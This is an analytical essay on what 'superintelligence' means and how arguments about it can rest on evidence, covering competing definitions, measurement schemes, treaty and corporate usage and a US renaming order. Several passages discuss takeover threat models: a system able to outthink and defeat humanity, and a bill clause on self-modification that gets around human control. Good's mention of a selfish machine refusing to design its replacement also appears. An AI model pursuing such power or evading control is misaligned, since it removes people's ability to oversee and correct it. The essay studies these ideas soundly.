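# What "superintelligence" means, and whether arguments about it can rest on evidence

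## The word and the two disputes about it

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all fields. Writers often shorten it to ASI, for artificial superintelligence. No such system exists. Merriam-Webster dates the noun's first known use to around 1822, but today's discussion goes back to the 1950s, when mathematicians took up the question of what would happen if people built a machine that thinks better than they do and then set it to work building machines.

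For decades, superintelligence was a subject for speculative essays. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, and independent mathematicians confirmed every step by computer (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Within a few months, AI, or people relying heavily on it, had also solved dozens of other open problems, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). AI's abilities are uneven across fields. The AI company OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test from outside mathematics (figures collected in AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026).

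### Narrow, general and superintelligent

The breadth of a system's abilities is distinct from their level. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, gives two opposite examples. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word in a passage of text, could attempt almost anything a user typed but were barely articulate.

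A narrow superhuman system is a machine that is far better than any human in one field but cannot work outside it. Many exist, including AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that a self-driving car cannot make a legal chess move when a chessboard is held up to its camera, and that the best chess program cannot find its way to city hall.

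Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs about as well as a human across most cognitive tasks. People disagree about whether it exists yet. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted test. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that AGI arrived years earlier, with language models. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed the term when it was unfashionable, has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster. A good part of their disagreement is about what "AGI" means, since they are looking at much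 the same machines.

Superintelligence, in the usual sense of the word, has no example, not even a disputed one. It is also unclear how far superintelligence lies beyond AGI, because that depends on how one defines AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, puts AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which leaves a lot of room above it. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion series, considers a stricter standard, on which a "human-level" machine must be at least as good as a person at every mental skill. The first machine to meet that standard would already be much better than people at many skills, and would look "very super-human".

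### Good's definition and Bostrom's

Most later definitions of superintelligence draw on two earlier ones. The first comes from Irving John Good, a British mathematician and colleague of Alan Turing. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is mainly about how brains work, but it begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the passage.

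The other definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote it as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program does not qualify, because it exceeds humans in only one domain. When Bostrom meant a machine with superhuman ability in one field, he named the field, as in "engineering superintelligence". He left open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious.

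The two formulas differ slightly, though many writers treat them as interchangeable. Good compared the machine with the cleverest individual in all intellectual activities. Bostrom wrote "humans", without specifying which, and "virtually all", which allows exceptions. His earlier definition was closer to Good's. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect far more intelligent than "the best human brains in practically every field", and counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community. He granted that they can do things no individual can, but said they are not intellects and are bad at many things one person can do easily; for example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

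### Machines that design machines

Good's definition might have stayed a curiosity without the argument in his next sentence. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition, which the version at Gizmodo includes.

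The process is now called recursive self-improvement. An AI system improves the means of producing AI systems, the resulting system does the same with greater skill, and the cycle repeats. Good had been working towards the idea for some years. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the proposal to have a good enough machine work on a better one to a 1959 paper of Good's, and reports that Turing already expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, supposed that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would cost many times as much, and one with that of the baby Newton only a small percentage more. One would then educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask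 it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good also considered that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing.

The definition implies that an ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than any person, but not that an explosion would come next. That depends on how hard each successive improvement is, which the definition doesn't specify. As a toy illustration, suppose that each machine designs a successor twice as capable as itself, and that the first design takes twelve months.

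- If each later design takes half as long as the one before, the times run 12 + 6 + 3 + … and never add up to more than 24 months. When a new machine is ready at month *t*, its capability is 24/(24 − *t*) times the starting level, which grows without limit as *t* approaches 24.
- If every design takes twelve months, capability is 2^(*t*/12) times the starting level. It doubles every year, indefinitely.
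- If each design takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements go first, capability is only 1 + *t*/12 times the starting level. Plotted at the moments when new machines appear, that is a straight line.

In all three cases, a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still, but only the first case is an explosion in the dramatic sense. Genewein and colleagues call that pattern hyperbolic growth and note that in finite natural systems, frictions usually slow the growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. They describe AI research carried out by AI as having only just begun, and nobody knows where the frictions set in. The calculation also assumes that "twice as capable" means something. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that describing intelligence as growing exponentially requires a single scale to measure it on, and they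 doubt that one exists.

### What the word picks out

Good's and Bostrom's definitions don't specify which people the machine must beat, at which tasks, or by how much. Merriam-Webster's definition is looser than either, covering an entity that surpasses humans overall or "in some particular measure of intelligence". A chess program would seem to qualify, so superintelligence in that sense has existed for years. Genewein and colleagues are stricter, reserving the term for a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts at virtually everything. Someone who says that superintelligence is already here and someone who says that it is decades away could therefore both be right under their own definitions.

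Some critics think the problem goes deeper than loose wording. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues against using "human-level intelligence" as a theoretical term. It says that people differ too much in upbringing, schooling and access to tools for "the level of a human" to be a fixed point. Even a representative person's skills would be adapted to a narrow range of tasks, so they would not measure general problem-solving. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, also question whether humans are general, and propose dropping AGI as a goal. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) more bluntly call the term vague and say its definitions mostly suit the finances of those who offer them, or the beliefs of a fringe.

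All three works are about AGI, and their objections apply only in part to superintelligence. If nobody can say where human level is, it is also unclear whether a machine near that level is above it. This matters much less for a machine far above human level. A machine far better than the best specialist in every field would exceed any human standard, so there would be no need to choose one. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do. Their proposal emphasizes learning, but it still compares AI with people, and somebody has to decide what is important. Even if a company has a financial reason to blur a term, as Hanna and Bender charge, it may still be possible to define the term precisely.

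### What could count as evidence

Even if everyone agreed on a definition, a second dispute would remain about how anyone could know what such a system would do, since nobody has observed one. Good acknowledged this uncertainty when he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Good nevertheless guessed when an ultraintelligent machine would arrive. In 1962 he guessed 1978. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, reproduces a sentence from 1965 in which he thought it more probable than not that one would arrive within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without one. This counts against Good as a forecaster but not against his main claim, which is that if people build such a machine, an intelligence explosion will follow. No observation made before the machine exists can directly contradict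 that conditional claim, so believers and sceptics have to argue over indirect evidence and how much of it is relevant.

Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to reason about superintelligence. One is to reason from below by extending the trends of present systems, though superintelligence may turn out to be very unlike what those trends suggest. The other is to reason from above, starting from the mathematics of an ideal agent that does as well as possible on average across all computable tasks. Results about this agent can be proved, but computers can only approximate it, and a limit on what any machine could achieve doesn't tell us what a particular machine will do. Neither approach answers most of what people want to know about superintelligence.

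Responses to the Riemann proof illustrate the argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky holds that the methods behind the proof should generalise to anything with results one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He compares the event to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, harmless for the moment. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result amazing but denies that it means AGI has arrived, since a brilliant mathematician guided the work over months. Marcus is talking about what a present system can do alone, whereas Yudkowsky is talking about what the same methods may yield next, so Marcus could be entirely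 right without refuting him. However, Yudkowsky's point assumes that methods that worked in mathematics will also work in AI research, which the proof does not show.

The dispute over evidence cannot be postponed until the dispute over the word is settled, because the same claim can need different support under different definitions. Good inferred that a superintelligence could design a better machine than its makers did. Suppose the word means a system that outperforms any large organised group of experts at tasks including machine design. The makers were presumably such a group, so the claim follows from the definition, provided that a better design is possible. Good, however, defined a superintelligence as a machine that far surpasses any one person. Thousands of engineers may have built such a machine together, and it could be a far better designer than each of them but a worse one than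 the whole team, in which case the claim is false. Testing the claim under this definition would require comparing the machine with the whole team, since outperforming individual engineers would not be enough.

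## What the definitions require

A definition of superintelligence has to specify four things. The first is the comparison class, meaning the people the machine competes against, which can be anything from a median adult to all of humanity. Whether Good was right about machine design depends on this choice. The second is breadth, meaning which tasks count and how many of them the machine may fail. The third is margin, meaning how far ahead the machine must be. The fourth, which is easy to overlook, is which tools the humans may use. For example, a grandmaster who would otherwise lose to a chess program can hold it to a draw if allowed to run the same program on a laptop.

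### Better than every human

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), better known as "Levels of AGI", rates AI systems on performance and generality. Performance starts at "emerging", which is about as good as an unskilled person, and rises through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso", which mean at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults. The top level, "superhuman", means outperforming all humans. Systems are also rated as either narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. A system that is both superhuman and general is an artificial superintelligence.

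The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill in question, so a machine's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. At the top level, the machine must therefore beat the best specialist at each task, a different person each time. No human comes close to doing that. Genewein and colleagues say that even a system that performs at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but exceeds that level in none, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between AGI and full superintelligence. Morris and colleagues would rate such a system expert or virtuoso.

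They are looser about breadth. A rating describes the minimum performance over "most" cognitive tasks, but they decline to say how many. They expect a very high percentage but not 100, since individual people are also inconsistent and still count as generally intelligent. They do not require physical tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to treating generality as all or nothing. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) offers graded levels instead. The objection matters here because neither "narrow" nor "general" would accurately describe a machine that could beat everyone at half of all cognitive tasks.

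In an update, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) say that a system's general level of ability sets its rating, which is a floor that individual abilities may spike far above. On this reading, a machine that is superhuman at mathematics but poor at planning has a low rating with a high spike in mathematics.

The top level does not specify how much better than humans a machine must be. A machine that is slightly better than the best human at each task outperforms 100% of humans, but it does not meet Good's requirement that it "far surpass" them or Bostrom's that it "greatly exceed" them.

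### Better than a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard. A single AI system may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so they compare it with groups of people to avoid arguing over whether it is an individual or a group. The standard on virtually every task is the best that people recruited from the entire human population could hypothetically do, whether as one brilliant individual or a group of the ideal size.

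More concretely, they require the system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and "cultural artifacts" (such as textbooks) available in 2010. Such a group is roughly the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. The system must also be faster, say by a factor of ten or more. For a group of 30,000, this means doing better within one calendar year than the group does in 300,000 person-years.

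Outperforming groups is a larger step beyond outperforming individuals than it may look, and a formal model can easily leave out the difference. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ both people and machines, calls an AI "supercompetent" if it beats every human in every productive domain. It reserves "superintelligent" for an AI that dominates every average mix of abilities an all-human firm could reach. But an average never exceeds the highest value in it, so a supercompetent AI also beats all the averages in those domains. Real organisations are hard to beat because they divide up work and do a great deal of it, which the model represents separately, through firm size.

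Nobody can run the contest that Genewein and colleagues describe, but historical results can partly substitute for it. Mathematicians had known of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 and had not proved it by 2010, so on that problem Alpöge and Claude together outdid what a whole field had managed with older tools. This is evidence about one task, but it is weaker evidence about the machine alone, because a mathematician guided it. The number theorists of the past were also never a coordinated team of tens of thousands. The many tasks that people already do well have no unsolved problem to use as a marker, so somebody would have to estimate how much better a huge team could have done.

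### The moving human baseline

The definition needs a cutoff date, even if 2010 looks arbitrary, because people with better technology and education can do more, so a standard defined by human performance rises over time. In the extreme case that Genewein and colleagues describe, the humans may use anything they can invent, so they can meet any challenge by first building an ASI and then giving it the task. No machine could reliably beat a group that has an equally good machine, so nothing would ever count as superintelligent. Limiting the humans to the tools of 2010 prevents this, provided that they could not get from there to an ASI in ten years, and Genewein and colleagues judge that they could not. The actual AI field did not build one between 2010 and 2020, although it was not working as a single coordinated project.

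Because this definition freezes the tools people may use, it can count a system as superintelligent even if the system has no great advantage over anyone alive. For example, a system built in 2040 might beat the 2010 experts at everything, while the people of 2040 could match it using AI tools of their own. A fixed date is useful for measuring progress, but judging what a system could do to people, or for them, requires comparing it with the people of its own time and whatever tools they have. Morris and colleagues made a similar point in 2023 about self-driving cars. They wrote that comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety technology is not very informative for judging whether the car is safe enough, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has some. They left open whether the humans in a comparison may use tools, and suspected that the answer would vary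 by task.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition without a date, which they call "human obsolescence". It compares the system working alone with the same system working alongside a large group of humans. If the two perform virtually identically, the humans are adding nothing, and the system is an ASI. They set this definition aside for two reasons. First, it sets a higher bar than the 2010 test, perhaps much higher, because people who amplify their abilities with AI might keep contributing long after the system had passed that test. Second, it could be misunderstood to mean that humans would no longer be needed. Even if they could add no thinking of their own, it would still take humans to use the system to produce things that humans find worthwhile.

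People also change the baseline. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recall that mastery of chess was considered a pinnacle of human intellect until machines achieved it, after which it no longer seemed enough. Specifying which tools the humans can use doesn't prevent this, because somebody still has to choose the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues would rather stop anchoring tests to human performance. They argue that the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited, so testing them one at a time would never end, and that researchers should instead measure how quickly a system adapts to a new task, including useful tasks outside the human range. That may well be a better guide for research, but their own target is still to exceed humans, so somebody has to specify which humans, and with what tools.

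### How large a lead

"Greatly exceeds" needs a number if anyone is to test it. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, supplies one. He sorts tasks into families, gives the machine and a team of human experts a quality score between 0 and 1 on each task, and defines the margin in a family as

*m* = *d* / (*s* / √*n*),

where *d* is the machine's average lead, *s* is the standard deviation of that lead from task to task, and *n* is the number of tasks. To count as superintelligent, the machine needs a margin of at least a published threshold, for example 2, in every family. It must also pass further tests of self-improvement, coordination, cost and innovation.

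This formula measures how confident one can be that the machine is ahead, and only weakly reflects how far ahead it is. With a lead of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the margin is 0.5 on 25 tasks, 2 on 400 tasks and 10 on 10,000 tasks. The machine is one percentage point better than the experts in each case, but it passes if there are enough tasks. Conversely, a machine with a large lead of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4 fails on five tasks, the smallest family Chojecki allows, because its margin is only 1.7.

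The comparison class is also unstable, because Chojecki lets the best existing automated system stand in for the human experts. Two equally good machines would then each fail the test when compared with the other, even if both were far better than any human. A further rule requires the machine to pass in 95% of families, but this has no effect because it must already pass in all of them. Chojecki acknowledges this and keeps the rule "as a reminder".

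He also proves that a certain kind of self-improving system, short of full AGI, will reach superintelligence after using a finite amount of resources. One of the theorem's assumptions is that wherever the system's margin is still too small, it keeps growing at no less than some fixed rate, which guarantees that it will eventually be large enough. People disagree about whether the margins of real systems would grow this way, but the theorem assumes it.

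Morris and colleagues' 2026 paper has a measure that does capture the size of the gap between machine and human scores. It subtracts the human average from the machine's score and divides by the standard deviation among humans. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition exam, humans averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the same model scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below.

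However, this measure stops registering improvement just where superintelligence would begin. Morris and colleagues suggest capping it at about 3 standard deviations above the average, so a machine slightly better than the top 0.1% of people gets the same score as one that is far better. The cap suits their purpose, which is to compare a model's strengths with its weaknesses. Many tests reach their limit sooner. The AIME has only fifteen questions, so a perfect score is just 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and a perfect score on the visual puzzles is just 1.6 above. Showing that a machine is far better than people requires tasks with no maximum score, such as unsolved problems, or a measure such as time. The factor of ten in Genewein and colleagues' definition is crude, but researchers can check it by timing the work.

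### Measured against all of humanity

The largest comparison class is everyone. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Bostrom described a machine whose abilities grow until it matches the human baseline, then the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. If its abilities continue to grow, it attains "strong superintelligence", a level "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". (The entry on superintelligence at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives the same phrase an unrelated meaning, to do with the system's architecture.)

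The seemingly large gap between outdoing tens of thousands of experts and outdoing eight billion people may be partly a matter of hardware. A system that can outdo any one research field could outdo all of them at once if there were enough computers to run copies of it. People also mostly don't coordinate, so humanity can't apply all its combined ability to one purpose, and an AI in conflict with humanity would face only the people who did coordinate.

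Some people who worry about AI takeover now use "overwhelming superintelligence" for a system that could outthink humanity strategically and defeat it. Companies and commentators increasingly use "superintelligence" for machines that are brilliant at a few things, and these people doubt they can preserve the old meaning, so they prefer a term clumsy enough that nobody else will want to use it. They can then discuss "moderate" superintelligences, which are smarter than any person but not individually a threat to everyone.

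The other definitions describe how well a system performs at tasks. Whether a system could defeat humanity also depends on people's defences, the resources it controls and whether anyone anticipates the threat. With better computer security, an overwhelming superintelligence could become a moderate one without any change to the system itself. A system could also count as overwhelming despite serious gaps in its abilities, if those gaps did not matter in a conflict with humanity.

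### Scoring one machine

A machine could prove major theorems and write most of the world's new software, yet fail at some everyday tasks. Current AI is not far from this. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI achievements, including the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force is added. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates several systems' abilities and finds that language and factual memory are among the strongest, while planning actions and object permanence (the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight) are among the weakest.

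Suppose a machine is scored on 100 cognitive tasks. It beats every human at 30 of them, including proving theorems and writing software. It is as good as a typical skilled adult at another 55. It does worse than most people at the remaining 15, which are everyday tasks such as rearranging a day's errands around a closed road.

| Definition | Superintelligent? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Merriam-Webster's looser sense | Yes | Surpassing humans in one measure is enough |
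| Good | No | It must far surpass people at every intellectual activity |
| Bostrom, 2014 | No | 30 tasks in 100 are not "virtually all" |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | No | It is superhuman at only 30 tasks |
| Chojecki | No | It fails any family made up of everyday tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | It could beat expert groups at 30 tasks at most |
| Human obsolescence | No | People can still help with the everyday tasks |
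| Strong superintelligence | No | Humanity as a whole is better at most tasks |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Unclear | It depends on what the machine can learn |
| Overwhelming superintelligence | Unclear | It depends on whether those 30 skills could defeat humanity |

For Bostrom's definition, the 55 ordinary tasks matter more than the everyday failures. Suppose the next version beats everyone at those tasks as well, by a wide margin, but still fails at the same 15. Good's definition would exclude it, while under Bostrom's, people could argue indefinitely about whether 85% is "virtually all". Yet such a machine might well be able to defeat humanity, since it is hard to see how trouble with errands would prevent that. A system could therefore be an overwhelming superintelligence before it meets Good's definition.

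The classification also depends on the threshold and on how tasks are counted. Morris and colleagues would call the original machine a "competent" AGI if 85% of tasks is enough, but only "emerging" if the rule is 90%. If mathematics, which counted as one task, is split into sixty branches that are counted separately, the machine is competent or better at 144 tasks out of 159, or 91%, and passes the stricter rule without having learned anything. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues, about AGI, that more evidence of capability cannot settle such disputes until people agree on what unit of achievement they are counting. The same is true of superintelligence, since another hundred theorems would not change any "no" in the table.

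### Whether the danger follows from the definition

If superintelligence means a system that could defeat humanity, the claim that a superintelligence could defeat humanity is true by definition and needs no evidence. One such definition appears in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the term twice. Its introduction describes AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", while the treaty's article of definitions describes AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

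Using both can make an argument look stronger than it is. Consider this version:

1. AI companies may soon build a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence could destroy humanity.
3. Therefore, AI companies may soon build something that could destroy humanity.

Scher and colleagues support the forecast by pointing out that, within five years, AI systems went from being unable to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions. They think a few more such years might push AI well beyond human level in nearly all domains. This is evidence about cognitive tasks, whereas the claim that a superintelligence could destroy humanity is true by definition only in the treaty's sense of the word. If the forecast uses the word in a different sense, the conclusion follows only with a further premise, that a machine much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks would be able to destroy them. That premise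 may be true, but it is a claim about the world and needs an argument.

Using the treaty's sense throughout makes superintelligence dangerous by definition, but it also makes the forecast harder to support, because exam results are weak evidence of whether anyone will soon build a machine that could destroy humanity. Neither sense implies that the machine would use its power, and Scher and colleagues argue for that separately. They point out that an AI's behaviour comes from hundreds of billions of numbers set during training, not from instructions developers write line by line, and that nobody can read those numbers well enough to give the system a chosen goal. Someone could accept their definition and reject this argument, or the reverse.

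Unpredictability is sometimes included in the definition too. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes a superintelligence as able to perform intellectual feats that no human or collection of humans can, and adds that it is "by definition unpredictable by us". The unpredictability is an extra claim, which doesn't follow from the ability to perform those feats. For example, an amateur playing against a chess program cannot predict its moves but can predict with great confidence that it will win.

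It makes sense for a treaty to define a thing by the harm it could do, since the treaty's purpose is to prevent that harm. But such a definition is a poor test, because nobody can directly test whether a system is able to destroy humanity. For enforcement, Scher and colleagues rely on a quantity inspectors can measure, the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. They would ban runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

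## How companies, campaigners and governments use the word

Outside the technical literature, what people mean by superintelligence tends to depend on what they want to do about it. Companies want to attract customers and investors for it, while campaigners want to stop it. The US government has used the word for every kind of AI since September 2026.

### Two corporate versions

In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published a short essay called *Personal Superintelligence*. He promised everyone "a personal superintelligence that helps you achieve your goals". It would also make its owner a better friend. He wrote that other companies wanted to use superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work. He describes what superintelligence would be for but not how capable it would have to be. An assistant could do much of what he promised without outperforming the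 best experts at anything.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has since used the word quite differently from Zuckerberg, who uses it for something a person owns. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes Wang as finding it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The two men could both be right only if they are describing different machines.

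Microsoft uses the term "humanist superintelligence". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, introduced it in November 2025 as AI that would "always work for, in service of, people and humanity". He wrote that such systems would "tend towards the domain specific" and gave medical diagnosis as one of his main examples. Under most of the technical definitions, a machine that diagnoses better than any doctor but does nothing else is a narrow superhuman system.

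Suleyman also defined humanist superintelligence as obedient, which makes it safe by definition. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty similarly includes danger in its definition of superintelligence. Microsoft still has to find out how to make a very capable system that reliably meets Suleyman's definition.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. According to the Statement, leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Sanders's Senate office (2026) quoted this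 demand in a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres, and named the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the demand's supporters.

The Statement's definition is close to the traditional meaning. It is stricter than Bostrom's 2014 definition about whom the AI must outperform, since it specifies all humans, and about as strict about the range of tasks. But "all humans" could mean each person individually or everyone working together, and the second reading matches Bostrom's "strong superintelligence". The Statement mentions human extinction and loss of control as concerns but doesn't include them in the definition.

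A 2023 open letter from the same institute called on laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model. That threshold was fairly clear, but it went out of date as soon as companies passed it. The 2025 threshold won't go out of date in the same way, but it is much harder to identify, and the Statement does not name anyone to judge whether scientists have reached a consensus or the public has agreed.

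### The renaming of AI in the United States

On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also quotes him as saying of the race with China that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

A week later, Trump met technology executives at the White House and then signed an executive order renaming AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) directs the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in its correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes the operative sentence, which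 also states that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting".

The order's stated reason for the change is that the newest systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". But its definition of Super Intelligence covers far more than those systems. Giella explains that the order uses the definition of artificial intelligence in existing federal law, a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A spam filter predicts which messages are junk, so it counts as Super Intelligence under the order. This mismatch is a better objection to the order than the complaint that today's AI is not impressive enough, because the order's reasoning would at most justify renaming the newest systems.

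The law has not changed. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the law firm Wiley explains that statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, and that federal law covers the same technologies as before. The order gives the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sixty days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, which only Congress could enact. Until it does, organisations have to work with two vocabularies. Dickey warns in *AI by any other name?* that these may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in every legal context.

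California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded within a day with his own order, which tells state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, objected that the new term already had another meaning. He predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a large language model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". Giella also quotes a defender of the change, Guy Zidkia, the founder of a company called mylo AI, who thinks the new name "acknowledges the direction" of the technology. Zidkia defines superintelligence as surpassing the best human minds in virtually every field, so on his account the new name describes something AI has not yet become.

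Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", but his own departments still use "AI". The State Department describes Pax Silica, its programme for securing the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then writes "AI" four times further down the page. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence in science, but half of the twelve projects listed from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names. Inside the Suits points out that none of this breaks the order, because it sets no date for the switch.

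The renaming matters to arguments about superintelligence mainly because it creates a new way to misread evidence. An official report that an agency has "deployed Super Intelligence" may be accurate and may refer to software for sorting forms. The renaming also leaves federal documents without a short name for the kind of machine that Good and Bostrom had in mind, unless a qualifier is added.

### Whether the word serves those who use it

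James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a more general complaint in *The Politics of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema. He treats superintelligence as a political story. If people believe superintelligence is coming whatever they do, the few companies building it look like the natural managers of the future, and harms AI already causes, such as intrusive surveillance, look minor by comparison. Hanna and Bender make a similar charge about AGI.

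Trump's remarks at the United Nations fit this account well. If superintelligence is a prize that one country will win, any rule that slows American companies looks like help for China. The next day, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to Wiley. Senator Bernie Sanders is a harder case for O'Sullivan, because he uses the same word to argue for taking decisions away from the companies. Sanders does accept the companies' forecast of what they are about to build, as O'Sullivan could point out, but that is a mistake only if the forecast is wrong, and the essay's argument about power cannot show that it is.

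The usual reply to O'Sullivan is that misuse of a word does not show that what it describes is impossible. For centuries, alchemists took money from patrons by promising to turn base metals into gold. Physicists have since turned lead into gold in particle accelerators, in amounts far too small to see. The alchemists' motives gave patrons good reason not to invest, but they were not evidence about whether transmutation was possible.

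Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight". His statement is weak evidence, because he was spending heavily on AI and trying to recruit researchers, and so had reason to write it whether or not it was true. Warnings from a campaigner whose funding depends on alarm are weak evidence for the same reason. Who paid for a proof doesn't matter if anybody can check it by computer.

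### Definitions in bills

Lawmakers cannot leave the meaning to the reader's sympathies, at least if they want a court to enforce it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced exactly a year before Trump's order, defines artificial superintelligence by three characteristics. An AI must have all three, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

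1. It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
3. It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

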